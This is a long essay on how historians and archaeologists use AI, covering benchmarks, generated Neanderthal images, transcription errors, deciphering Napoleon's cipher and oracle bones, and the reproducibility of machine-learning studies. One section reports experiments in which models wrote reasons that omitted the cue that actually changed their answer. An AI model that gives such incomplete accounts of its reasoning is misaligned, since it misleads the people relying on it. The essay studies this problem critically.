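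Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five such tests. Performance fell sharply when the questions were not in the training data or went beyond Western history, and when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. He concludes that models recognise patterns well but cannot yet reason historically. He submitted the article in November 2025, so his conclusion does not cover models released in 2026. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of models that write out intermediate steps before answering, found that nobody had systematically compared them with other models on historical tasks.

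Members of the Seshat team have since tried language models as research assistants. Collecting data by hand takes years, and collaborators in Hong Kong had hired more than 100 assistants for one archaeological database (Zsambok 2026, *Persuasively Wrong*). To identify periods of crisis in past states (Reddish 2026, *The Feverish Library*), the team used models to gather data on assassinations, civil wars and rural uprisings in 571 societies. Holder (2026) describes in *Unravelling Hallucinations* how people then checked the data.

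This use creates a new risk of circularity. If unchecked output entered Seshat and someone later used Seshat to test a model, the model could score well by repeating another model's mistake. The databank could reduce the risk by marking every entry that began as model output. Checkers would also need to look for uprisings that the model missed.

### How old is the scholarship behind a generated Neanderthal?

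Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, generated pictures and descriptions of a day in the life of a Neanderthal. They asked GPT-3.5 for 100 paragraphs with a plain prompt and 100 with a prompt that called the model an expert. DALL-E 3 made 400 pictures from plain and "expert" prompts. For half of the pictures, the system first expanded the prompt into a longer description, as it normally does.

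The comparison material was 2,063 abstracts of scholarly articles, published between 1923 and 2023, that mention Neanderthals. A network called CLIP turned each abstract, generated paragraph and picture into a list of 512 numbers. Its developers had trained it on 400 million images with captions, so that a picture and a matching text get similar lists. For a generated item u and the abstracts v₁ to vₙ of a given year, the average distance is:

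D(year) = [(1 − cos(u, v₁)) + … + (1 − cos(u, vₙ))] / n

Magnani and Clindaniel averaged the 20 years with the smallest distances, a quarter of all the years with abstracts. The averages fell in the early 1960s for the texts, the early 1970s for the expanded prompts, and the late 1980s and early 1990s for the pictures.

These dates are hard to interpret as the age of the scholarship. Even a perfectly current description could not be dated later than about 2013, the average of the 20 most recent years. Twenty years picked at random would average somewhere between about 1973 and 1983, depending on which years lack abstracts, and the dates for the expanded prompts and some of the pictures are close to that range. Years with few abstracts, probably mostly early ones, also have more erratic averages, so they can more easily end up among the 20 closest.

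The early date for the texts is further from chance, but it could reflect their style as well as their content. A simple story about waking in a cave may resemble a short, general abstract from 1960 more than a technical one about ancient DNA. Magnani and Clindaniel could calibrate the measure by applying it to recent popular accounts by archaeologists. If it also dated those to the 1960s, it would be responding to genre. They have published their code and generated material, so others can try this too.

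They also inspected typical pictures, and these observations do not depend on the measure. The Neanderthals were stooped and hairy, with exaggerated brows, as in drawings from the early twentieth century. Muscular men dominated, and only one of the four representative pictures showed a child. Some pictures included thatched roofs, ladders, glass and metal, which appeared tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals. A picture can therefore combine an outdated idea of Neanderthal bodies with much later technology, so it cannot be assigned a single date.

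Magnani and Clindaniel suspect that access to publications is part of the cause. Most of the 378 full articles they could download dated from 1927 or earlier, because older works are out of copyright in the United States. If developers trained the models on similarly accessible texts, old ideas would have extra influence. The developers have not disclosed their sources. GPT-3.5 and DALL-E 3 are several generations old, so the results do not show what current systems produce.

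### Transcriptions that read too well

Historians also use language models to transcribe and catalogue documents. They can check the results against the original pages, but the errors may be hard to see. Older text-recognition software often turns a smudged word into nonsense, which a reader notices, while a language model is more likely to misread it as a real word that fits the sentence.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

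p(word | image, context) ∝ p(image | word) × p(word | context)

Suppose the ink in a ledger fits "wey", an old unit of weight, three times as well as "way". If the training texts make "way" twenty times as likely in that position, the probability of "way" is 20/23, or 87 per cent. A language model does not calculate the two factors separately, but its training on text can likewise make it favour the more common word over the one that better fits the ink. The ink model used on the Herculaneum scrolls largely avoided this problem because it saw less than a millimetre of papyrus at a time and had no training in Greek.

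Modernised spelling is a related error. In Russian texts from before the spelling reform of 1918, models may change *дѣло* to *дело* and drop the final letter of *миръ*. Editors of modern reprints made the same changes, so they are common in the training texts. The old spelling distinguished *миръ*, "peace", from *міръ*, "world", but both are *мир* in modern spelling, so a historian searching the transcriptions for one word would also find the other. Modernising also removes spellings that can help to date a document, as they do for Athenian decrees.

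An average error rate may hide such changes. If a page has 2,000 characters and the model drops 60 final hard signs, it has copied 97 per cent of the characters correctly, but the transcription no longer shows how the author used that letter. Counting modernised words separately from random misreadings would reveal these changes.

RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, publishes regularly updated scores for models on small sets of historical documents with human-checked answers. One task is extracting authors, dates and other bibliographic details from page images. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 82.77 points out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 82.68 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 82.54. These differences are negligible, since another run of GPT-6 Astra scored 80.72. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 78.67 in one run and 31.63 in another the same week. A historian therefore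 needs to test the exact prompt and settings she plans to use on pages from her own archive.

RISE ranks models by their best run on each task, which favours models with more attempts. It marks overall differences that are within sampling error. The score cannot show whether a model left a missing publisher blank or supplied a plausible name, which is the worse error in a library catalogue.

Models can also make errors when they interpret documents. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested how well seven models classify the content of ethnographic texts. The accuracy of six varied significantly by region, and four of those six did worse on texts about North America, although models tend to answer questions about that region well from memory. The study suggests that differences in writing conventions, ritual complexity or training data could be responsible,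 but does not settle the cause. A model that recalls facts about a region well may therefore still misread documents from it.

### Do the written reasons match the calculation?

Many current models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and Hauser and colleagues asked for such steps in the Seshat test. Unlike a saliency map, these steps can affect the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. But the steps may leave out some of what affected the answer.

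Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons include what influenced its answer by planting a cue and checking whether the reasons mention it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasons that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both experiments show that a sensible argument can omit what changed the answer, but the percentages do not apply directly to a historian using a model from 2026, because developers have since replaced these models and neither experiment concentrated on history.

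The wording of a historian's question can influence a model's answer. If she writes, "I think grain prices caused this revolt. What does the evidence suggest?", the model may produce four good points about grain prices. She could test this by asking again in a new conversation, with a new tax in place of grain prices. If the model now attributes the revolt to the tax without mentioning her suggestion, its stated reasons did not show what decided the answer. She could also insert a false price into the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the conclusion stays the same, the price probably had little effect on it.

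She can still check the evidence in the argument, just as a numismatist could check a model's claims about a heavy diadem. But a long argument deserves no extra trust for its length. Checking every step will not reveal evidence the model left out, so she would have to search for that herself, preferably before reading the answer.

### Models trained only on old texts

General models can also introduce modern ideas into their accounts of the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that after extra training on period texts, a model produced imitations that an automated judge could not tell from authentic writing, but human readers still could. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on texts written before a chosen date.

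Language models appeal to historians partly because historians cannot rerun the past. The same essay cites the New Woman novels, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century, although nobody can measure by how much. Researchers could train one model with these novels and another without them, then compare what the two write about marriage. Any difference would show the novels' effect on the model, not on their readers.

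Some behavioural scientists hope that language models could reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings they were trained on. *Chronologic* (2026) quotes this idea but proposes a more limited test, in which a model answers as a particular kind of person would, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s. The answer must be accurate, suit that person's social position and match the style of the period.

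The claim depends first on keeping later texts out of the training data. A book from 1850 may survive only in a scan of a 1920 edition with a new introduction and notes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, used a modern language model to sort books by date and checked the results. If the modern model judged books by their style, later imitations could have entered the training data.

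One way to look for leakage is to compare how well a model predicts texts from before and after its cutoff. The usual measure is:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes

A lower value means better prediction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives these values for several models:

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
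| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |

TypewriterLM's values correspond to an average probability of about 42 per cent per character for the earlier text and 33 per cent for the later text. Leakage would improve prediction of the later text and lower the ratio, but TimeCapsuleLLM's ratio could also be low because the model predicts the earlier text poorly. A few paragraphs about the First World War in the training data would also barely change an average over thousands of pages. Testing particular facts is more sensitive to such leaks. Researchers could give the 1913 model a sentence about the shooting of an archduke and check whether it assigns Sarajevo a much higher probability than similar cities.

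*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one imitated a statistical report and invented its figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines later. After a neutral newspaper opening, it produced a birth notice. The paper argues that removing the prejudice would make the model less useful for historical research, and says the stereotype shows only that such writing can be elicited.

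Neither result shows how many people in Galicia held these views. A columnist could contribute 200 articles to the training data, while a thousand villagers who wrote nothing would contribute none. Editors, censors and later librarians also helped decide which texts survived. *Chronologic* adds that a model may smooth out differences among the writers included. To study the tavern-keeper stereotype, a historian could search the original newspapers and learn who used it, when, and who objected. The model gives only a new passage with no author or date, though it could suggest phrases to search for.

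### Archaeologists' arguments for and against

Magnani and Clindaniel's *Artificial Intelligence and Archaeological Illustration* (2023), which preceded their Neanderthal study, proposed a way of using image generators and argued that these tools could let people without artistic training illustrate the past. An archaeologist with no budget for an artist could try several versions of a scene and compare them.

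Tenzer and colleagues say language models can help publishers of archives find personal information and possible copyright infringements before documents go online. They also repeat another archaeologist's argument that automation can make research easier to reproduce by applying the same definitions everywhere. But they warn that models dominated by one language or culture could privilege some histories over others, and they worry that replacing volunteers would give the public finished results but no part in producing them.

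Mike Toner, writing in *American Archaeology* in 2026, asked ChatGPT 5.1 about its limitations. It replied that archaeological records are often incomplete, inconsistent and in incompatible formats, whereas models need large, clean sets of labelled data. Archaeologists can confirm much of this from their own records, but ChatGPT generated the reply without examining its training data.

An article in SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, argues that archaeologists understand remains better when they draw them, and that they lose a way of producing knowledge if they hand the work to AI. It still encourages critical experiments with image generators. Someone drawing a shelter has to decide how the poles met and what covered them, and may discover that the excavation recorded neither. An image generator will fill in the roof without showing that this evidence is missing.

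## Deciphering codes and scripts: results that can be checked without an explanation

A language model's written reasons can be unreliable, but this matters less when a reader can test the answer itself, as with many ciphers. A solution to a long cipher is far easier to test than a proposed reading of an ancient character, even though ciphers and undeciphered scripts both look like rows of unfamiliar signs.

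### A coded letter to General Marmont

In March 1809, as France prepared for war with Austria, Napoleon told his stepson Eugène de Beauharnais, the viceroy of Italy, to send General Marmont a coded account of the positions of the French and allied armies. Marmont's troops were in Dalmatia, cut off from the main army by the Adriatic. The coded letter, which a French army journal reproduced in 1969, has one line of plain French followed by 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented symbols.

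In September 2026, Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter ordered by Napoleon. He told Live Science that he had supplied one low-resolution scan and one prompt (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*). The model transcribed about 1,300 marks and sorted them into 155 different signs. The cipher uses homophonic substitution, which gives common letters several signs each so that a frequent letter such as E doesn't stand out.

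The first values came from a partial key in ARCSI's *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont*, a table that the cryptology historian Daniel Tant had catalogued. The table lists about 40 signs for letters of the alphabet. For example, 22 stands for A, and L can be 59 or *e*. Press accounts mention only 33 signs, perhaps because the others do not occur in the letter. Those 33 account for about a third of the text.

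Church says the model found the table by searching the web, and that nobody had linked it to this letter before. He suspects "Grammont" is a slip for "Marmont". Financial Express reports instead that Church supplied the table. Who found the table affects how much credit the model deserves, but not whether the reading is right.

Astra then wrote a program to find the remaining values by simulated annealing. Such a program starts with a guessed key and scores how closely the resulting text resembles French. It changes one value at a time and keeps every improvement. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, by an amount d, with a probability of:

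exp(−d / T)

T starts high and falls, so the program explores widely at first and narrows its search later. According to Do Rzeczy's *AI odczytała tajne pismo Napoleona. Ludziom nie udało się przez 200 lat*, the model compared possible solutions with French texts by Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont himself. It found that 29 of the signs stood for whole words.

The model ran for about six hours, and Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) reports that Church's own work took a few evenings. Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers on his website, Cryptiana, to check the result. Tomokiyo confirmed it and marked the cipher as solved. Church also published the solution with a script that regenerates the reading, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six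 hours*.

### How long must a message be?

Suppose an English message consists of four signs, 7 4 9 9. It could be "ball", "tell", "miss" or "fuss", and nothing in the message shows which is right. In a longer message, if 9 stands for L in one word, it must stand for L in every other word, so a wrong key soon produces nonsense.

In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how much text is enough. He called this length the unicity distance, U:

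U = log₂(number of possible keys) / D

D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how much more predictable its letters are than random ones. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. A letter in ordinary prose carries only about 1.5 bits, because its neighbours make it partly predictable. That figure is a common estimate for English and should be roughly right for French, so D is 4.7 − 1.5, or 3.2.

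If each of the 155 signs in Marmont's letter could stand for any of 26 letters, there are 26¹⁵⁵ possible keys:

U = 155 × 4.7 / 3.2 ≈ 228 signs

Beyond that length, each additional sign divides the expected number of false keys by about nine. The letter is more than five times as long as it needs to be, so a completely different key has practically no chance of turning it into coherent French.

This estimate is too simple, because some signs stand for words and the scan is blurred. Suppose each of 29 unidentified signs could be any of 1,000 words, and the solver could choose among four readings for one mark in ten. The unicity distance then rises to about 390 signs, still far below 1,300.

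A shorter cipher leaves much less room for error. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, says Claude Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes to solve a message of 64 numbers that the journal *Notes and Queries* published as an open problem in 1899. The table shows how long each message would have to be if it used homophonic substitution with letters only.

| Message | Length | Different signs | U at 1.5 bits per letter | U at 2.5 bits per letter |
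|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Marmont | About 1,300 | 155 | 228 | 331 |
| *Notes and Queries* cipher | 64 | 32 | 47 | 68 |

The higher information figure is safer for a short message, which has little context to make a letter predictable. On that figure, 64 numbers are not quite enough. Vals AI adds that earlier solvers had tried homophonic substitution without success and had missed a clue. A solver who can choose the type of cipher as well as the key has more ways to find a false solution, so a convincing answer to this puzzle would need a simple rule that accounts for all 64 numbers.

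Tomokiyo says people using AI have cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reports that he expects some to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to work with.

### What coherent French leaves open

The unicity distance rules out a completely different key, but a key with 150 correct values and five wrong ones would still produce readable French. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, five signs in Marmont's letter remain ambiguous because they occur only once. If such a sign stood for the number of regiments, the sentence would make equally good sense with several values.

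Running Church's script confirms that his key produces his text from his transcription, but it does not test the transcription, which the model also made. To check it, someone who had not seen the solution could copy out a few rows from the scan and apply the key to them. Church could also fit a key to the first 18 rows, which contain about 975 signs and are plenty for this, and see whether it turns the last six into French.

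The decoded text can also be checked against outside evidence. Michael Rowe, a historian at King's College London, points out that Napoleon's instructions to Eugène survive and show what the coded message should contain. Their agreement with the decoded text would be even stronger evidence if the solver had not used the instructions. A book published in 1865 prints part of Napoleon's order but breaks off in the middle of a sentence about not letting a handful of opponents hold Marmont back. The deciphered letter completes the sentence with "a gathering of rabble". Because the printed passage lacks those words, it could not have been their source, but it also cannot confirm them.

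Ruth Selman of the UK's National Archives could check a decipherment against both a second solution and another document. In 2025, she invited readers to decipher a letter that William Perwich had sent from the court of Louis XIV in 1670. Selman reports in *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* that two solutions arrived by email. Both made sense as a columnar transposition, a cipher that writes a message in a grid and reorders the columns. The Venetian ambassador's report of the same day matched the gossip in the letter.

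Even with a correct decipherment of a letter, historians still have to decide whether its contents are true. Zack White, a historian at the University of Portsmouth, says that Napoleon had 60,000 fewer troops than the number given in the letter to Marmont. The letter's new date, late March 1809 instead of 1807, likewise depends on its contents and on related correspondence.

### Three thousand unread characters

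The 29 word signs in Marmont's letter are harder to confirm than the letter signs. A sign for E appears in dozens of words, while a sign for "general" has to fit only the few places where someone is named or addressed. Most of the evidence for it comes from the surrounding words, which the solver can read because other signs spell them out.

Scholars of early Chinese writing face this problem with almost every new character. About 3,000 years ago, the kings of the Shang dynasty consulted their ancestors and gods, and diviners carved records of the questions on bones and turtle shells. More than 150,000 fragments survive, according to the newsletter article *Legible at Last*. They contain at least 4,500 different characters, and about 3,000 remain undeciphered, many because they occur only a few times or on broken pieces.

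Each character generally writes a word or part of one, so working out the sign for "millet" does not reveal the sign for "drought". Suppose an unread character could be any of 1,000 words, and that one inscription leaves a tenth of them possible. Three inscriptions that narrow the choice independently would leave one word:

1,000 × (1/10)³ = 1

But divination records repeat the same formulas. If all three inscriptions contain the same question, whether to offer [?] to an ancestor, the second and third add almost no information, and 100 words remain possible. If the character is a place name, the context may show that it refers to a place, but not how people pronounced it or what it meant.

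AlphaOracle, a system published in 2026 in the journal *The Innovation*, combines several kinds of evidence. Its corpus contains 73,883 rubbings, 45,364 scans and 23,755 scholarly studies. It follows the order in which a philologist would work:

- **Form.** It examines the shape of the character. A scholar would look for familiar components and for similar characters in later scripts.
- **Context.** It considers the surrounding inscription, which may show whether the character names an offering, an action or a person.
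- **Later literature.** It turns to the classical texts that copyists handed down, where the proposed word may appear in a similar use. A word that died out before those texts would leave no trace in them.

The system attaches a report of the evidence to each proposed reading. An epigrapher can consult the rubbings and studies it cites and decide whether they support the reading. Unlike Church's solution, a proposed reading has to be argued for from such evidence, so the report is a necessary part of the result. The report could still mislead by leaving out an inscription in which the reading makes no sense. A complete list of the character's occurrences would let a scholar check for such omissions.

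*Legible at Last* gives no accuracy figure for AlphaOracle and names no reading that specialists have accepted. The system could be tested on characters that scholars can already read, but the 23,755 studies probably discuss many of those, so it could retrieve the answer instead of working it out. Researchers could avoid this by giving it only studies published before, say, 2000, and testing it on characters whose readings specialists have agreed on since then. Even this test would probably be easier than deciphering the remaining characters, because those that scholars have already deciphered tend to have better evidence.

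For characters without an accepted reading, the researchers could hide one of the inscriptions in which a character occurs and ask for a reading based on the rest. They could then check whether that reading fits the hidden inscription better than a few alternatives do. Newly excavated bones would provide the same test without the need to hide an inscription.

### Lost scripts with known answers

Other programs try to decipher a whole script at once by comparing it with a related language. *On automatic decipherment of lost ancient scripts* (Tamburini, 2025) describes the usual two-step method. The program starts with a provisional pairing of signs from the two scripts. It uses this pairing to match words of common origin, such as Ugaritic and Hebrew *mlk*, "king", then uses the matches to improve the pairing. Hebrew's 22 letters can be paired with different signs from Ugaritic's 30 in about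 7 × 10²⁷ (30!/8!) ways, so the program cannot try them all.

Snyder and colleagues tested an early system of this type on Ugaritic, a language of ancient Syria that scholars can already read. It matched 29 of the 30 signs to the right Hebrew letters, but found the right related Hebrew word for only 60 per cent of the words. Later researchers tested systems on Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greek, and on Gothic.

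Tamburini's system uses a form of simulated annealing in which several searches influence one another. It represents a possible solution as a list of numbers, without repeats, one for each sign of the known script. If the lost script has L signs, the number sⱼ gives the partner of known sign j:

lost sign = remainder when sⱼ is divided by L

With 30 lost signs and numbers up to 60, both 7 and 37 map to lost sign 7. Two known signs can therefore share one lost sign, as they might if the older script did not distinguish two sounds. Tamburini also wanted the system to accept sign values that palaeographers already know and to allow for broken signs. He reports that it identifies related words better than earlier systems on the established tests and three new ones.

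These tests measure success fairly because the answer is known, but knowing the answer also makes them easier than a real decipherment. A researcher who tests a program on Ugaritic already knows that Hebrew is a good language to compare it with, whereas nobody knows which language, if any, is close enough to the one behind Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete. A program will also find some matches between unrelated languages when words are short and signs can be paired flexibly. Researchers could measure this by running the program on Ugaritic and Basque, for example, and comparing the score with the one for Hebrew. Luo and colleagues devised a measure of closeness between languages that correctly identified relatives of Gothic and Ugaritic. They also applied their method to Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain.

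Researchers disagree about whether some sets of symbols encode language at all. Rao and colleagues argued that the signs of the Indus Valley civilisation are writing, because the next sign is about as hard to predict as in known languages. Sproat tested such methods on a larger range of symbols and found none of them reliable. His own measure, based on repetition, classified the Indus signs as non-linguistic. Image networks cannot settle the question, because they identify only the shapes of signs. One recognises the most common Indus sign, the "jar", with 92 per cent accuracy. Many Indus inscriptions have only a few signs, so even a correct reading would be hard to distinguish from a false one.

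### Correcting hieroglyphs stage by stage

Egyptian hieroglyphs have been deciphered, but few people can read them. At CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, researchers from Cambridge and several Russian institutions presented a prototype that translates hieroglyphs from photographs. Ilya Makarov, one of the developers, explains in Kommersant's *Раскопать смысл* that it works in stages. One model finds the rows and columns, another separates the signs, and a third identifies each sign and the direction it faces, which determines the reading order. The system then gives each sign its code from Alan Gardiner's standard catalogue of hieroglyphs, writes out the words in Latin letters and translates them into English.

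An Egyptologist can correct any stage and rerun the later ones. For example, the signs G1 (a vulture) and G4 (a buzzard) look similar but stand for different sounds. If the system has confused them, she can change the code and see whether the translation changes. A numismatist using the coin model could not run the same kind of test on the diadem.

Correcting mistakes early matters because they carry into later stages. If the system recognised 95 per cent of signs correctly and its errors were independent, it would read a whole four-sign word correctly only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). A later stage might use context to repair some of the misread words, but it could also turn a wrong sign into a plausible translation.

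Few labelled photographs exist, so the developers trained the system partly on artificial images. They took sequences of signs from real Egyptian texts, arranged them by the rules of the script and generated pictures of them in various styles. They also trained a single model to translate directly from images, but it performed noticeably worse.

Makarov says the system almost never "hallucinates", because it must choose each sign from a fixed catalogue. This prevents it from inventing a new sign, but not from mistaking a crack in the stone for an existing one. He also considers a translation without intermediate steps almost useless to scholars because they cannot verify it. That goes too far, since an Egyptologist could check it against her own translation of the inscription. The intermediate steps mainly save her time by showing where the two translations diverge. The developers had professional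 Egyptologists check the output, which was possible because earlier scholars had worked out the script and the language.

### When a reading needs reasons

Scholars can accept a decipherment without knowing whether the key came from a model, an archive or a lucky guess, provided it meets three conditions. A fixed table of values must turn the whole text into a known language. The text must be much longer than the minimum needed to work out the table. The solver must not have adjusted the table or the transcription to make difficult lines fit.

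An unread oracle bone character usually appears in too little text to check a proposed reading, which may affect only three or four inscriptions. The Indus signs have the same problem, and they may also record an unknown language. Scholars then have to weigh the arguments for each reading, and a program that returned only the most probable word would give them little to evaluate. More text would help more than a better explanation, because a single new bone that uses the character in a different kind of sentence could rule out most of the candidate readings.

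## How far published machine-learning studies can be checked

Outsiders found faults in the Herculaneum project's code because the project had published it, and the audit of the bone-mark classifiers needed image sets from earlier articles. Two reviews from 2025 give some idea of how far other archaeological studies can be checked.

### What the reviews counted

*Machine Learning Applications in Archaeological Practices* (Bellat, Orellana Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviews 135 English-language journal articles published between 1997 and 2022. The team ran two searches. A script searched five databases and kept 145 records with the right keywords in the title or abstract, and the researchers screened 300 Google Scholar results by hand and kept 93. Only 42 records were on both lists. They then rejected 61 of the 196 combined records, mostly ones the script had wrongly included.

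Such a small overlap suggests that both searches missed relevant articles. Suppose all 61 rejected records came from the script's list alone. That list then had 84 relevant articles, and the formula for estimating unseen sites from two searches gives:

84 × 93 / 42 = 186 articles

By this rough estimate, the review covers about 73 per cent of the relevant articles. It stops at 2022, so it includes no large language models.

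Neural networks and ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models, make up about two-thirds of the models in the review. In 45 per cent of the 147 applications in the articles, researchers were either looking for structures, mostly in images taken from above, or classifying artefacts. Three-quarters of the applications sort things into categories, so they usually depend on labels that someone assigned beforehand.

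Bellat and colleagues rated 79 applications as successful, 40 as mixed and 15 as unsuccessful, following the articles' own assessments where possible. Four had no clear outcome. The team grouped the other nine separately because their methods had serious problems, even if the authors had reported success. The true number of flawed studies is probably higher, because reviewers can find only the problems that an article or its files reveal. The 79 successes may also overstate how often such projects succeed, since failed projects are less likely to be published.

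The review found that 70 per cent of the articles were free to read. It gives no equivalent figure for data or code, whose availability the team did not record for every study.

*Machine Learning Applications in Use-Wear Analysis* (Eleftheriadou, McPherron and Marreiros, 2025) reviews 48 papers and reports how many shared their code. Use-wear analysts study polish, scratches and other traces on tools to work out how people used them. Thirty-three of the papers are about bone, 14 are about stone tools and one is about wood, so the totals mainly describe bone studies. Researchers wrote their own scripts for 38 of the papers and shared them for 22. Nine papers used ready-made software, and seven of those used licensed products.

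Seven of the reviewed papers gave no measure of performance. Only 12 included learning curves, which show how a model's accuracy or loss changes during training, both on the training examples and on a separate validation set. A wide gap between the two curves suggests overfitting. The gap was small in eight of the ten cases that Eleftheriadou and colleagues could compare, and they consider the models acceptable overall.

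That judgement may not hold for the papers without learning curves, whose authors may have been less careful. Learning curves also cannot reveal data leakage, because a model affected by it will do well on both the training and validation data, and the two curves will stay close together.

### Errors that shared files revealed

Bellat and colleagues describe several problems that they could find only because researchers had shared their files. In 2019, Moclán and colleagues trained models to tell whether people, hyenas or wolves had broken a bone. Their published spreadsheet has a row for each broken surface, with up to six rows for one fragment. Each row also includes facts about the whole fragment, such as its length. If the team divided the rows randomly between training and testing, a model could have used these facts to match test rows to fragments in its training data.

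The spreadsheet is also missing at least one row. Each fragment with exactly two broken surfaces should have two rows, but the hyena-broken bones have an odd number of rows for such fragments. A reader can find this without knowing anything about machine learning. In 2020, Moclán and colleagues applied the same approach to archaeological bones and drew firm conclusions, but they did not publish the data or code, so outsiders can suspect that the later study has the same problems but cannot confirm it.

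In the dispute over bone marks, Abellán and colleagues published code in 2022 with their reply to McPherron and colleagues. Bellat and colleagues found a counting error in the code that left the last variable out of training, and they could not get another part to run. They are not certain that the main results came from this version of the code.

The reviewers are not neutral here, since at least one of them had contributed to the criticism that Abellán and colleagues were answering. McPherron also co-wrote the use-wear review. But readers can open the file and check for the counting error themselves.

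Shared files are often not enough to repeat an analysis. In *Is Archaeology a science?* (2025), the archaeologist Ben Marwick surveys a year of reproducibility reviews at the Journal of Archaeological Science, in which a reviewer tries to obtain the published results from the authors' data and code. Common problems were missing data, poor documentation and unspecified dependencies (the other programs a script needs to run). If a program's default settings have changed since the analysis, a script that relies on it may give different results or stop working.

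Marwick's own study passed this kind of test. Queffelec (2026), in *Replication report for Marwick (2025) “Is archaeology a science?”*, reproduced the calculations in its first part and then repeated the analysis with data from another source. Marwick's study compares publication patterns and does not train a model to interpret remains, so it was probably easier to rerun than most work in this field.

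### What a critic needs

These cases and the earlier ones suggest six kinds of material that an outsider needs to contest a claim.

| Material | What can go unseen without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images or texts | Spurious cues and unrepresentative examples | Early and late coins photographed on different backgrounds |
| Labels, and who assigned them | Circularity and mistaken labels | Coin dates copied from a single old catalogue |
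| Split between training and test data | Data leakage | Surfaces of one broken bone in both sets |
| Code and fitted model | Programming errors and unreported settings | A variable left out of training |
| Cases the model got wrong | Errors concentrated in one kind of evidence | Trampling marks classified as cuts |
| Results from a simpler method | A complex model that adds little | Dating every scroll to 150 BC |

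A study's list of training and test images needs to identify the physical object each image came from. If the entries are only "image 412, training" and "image 413, test", readers can't tell whether both images came from the same bone. The study also needs to give the basis for each label, such as an inscription, an experiment or a specialist's opinion. If several specialists classified an object, readers need the answer each gave before discussing it with the others, because they can't see disagreements from the final label alone.

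To test a particular result, such as a manuscript's date, a critic needs the fitted model that produced it as well as the code, because retraining may produce a model that gives a different date. With the fitted model, the critic could also run tests that the study did not include, such as covering part of an image or changing the spelling of a word.

A single score can hide the failures completely. Archaeologists often report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

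F1 = 2 × correct finds / (2 × correct finds + false alarms + misses)

A model can have a high F1 score for one class even if it never recognises the other. Suppose a test has 146 cut marks and 12 crocodile marks, and the model identifies 135 of the cut marks, misses 11, and classifies every crocodile mark as a cut. Its F1 score for cut marks is 270 / (270 + 12 + 11), or 0.92. Bellat and colleagues warn of a case like this and want researchers always to publish the full table of right and wrong classifications. They also note that simpler statistics may often be sufficient, which readers can judge only if researchers report a comparison.

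A critic who could rerun the analysis might still miss an error in the evidence. The journal American Antiquity distinguishes between reproducing a result with the same data and code and replicating a study with new data. Rerunning the coin model, for example, would only repeat any mistakes from the 1930s catalogue.

### Rules and advice on using AI

In 2024, Tenzer and colleagues called for ethical guidelines on AI in archaeology, but warned that common standards would be difficult because laws and working conditions differ so much between countries. Journals and professional bodies have since issued both binding rules and advice, most of which focus on whether authors disclose their use of AI.

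The American Journal of Archaeology's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* forbids authors from using generative AI to write any part of a manuscript. Authors who used AI tools in their research must tell the editors and describe the use in a footnote. The editors can demand revisions, reject an article or cancel its publication.

Early American Studies' *AI Policy* (2026) requires authors to name the tool, give the prompts, and explain why and at what stage they used it. Where possible, they should provide enough information for readers to reproduce or evaluate the tool's role, and they should say when exact reproduction is impossible. The editors treat undisclosed use as a breach of publication ethics.

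Neither policy specifically requires labels, the training split or failed cases. A scholar could meet the American Journal of Archaeology's disclosure rule with an accurate footnote and still give readers no way to test the model.

Rules about data and code are more useful to a critic. American Antiquity requires every article to state where readers can find its data, and generally does not accept an offer to supply them on request. Authors may also choose to ask an editor to rerun their code. Antiquity's *Submission Guidelines* (2025) require authors to confirm that they accept the publisher's AI policy, but only encourage them to share data and code. According to Bellat and colleagues, Peer Community Journal's archaeology section asks for all the data, scripts and code behind a study.

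Other bodies mainly offer guidance. Open Library of Humanities' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) requires authors to consult its guidelines but does not require its journals to publish an AI declaration with every article. The Archives & Records Association's *AI Preparedness Guidelines for Archivists* (2026) are advisory.

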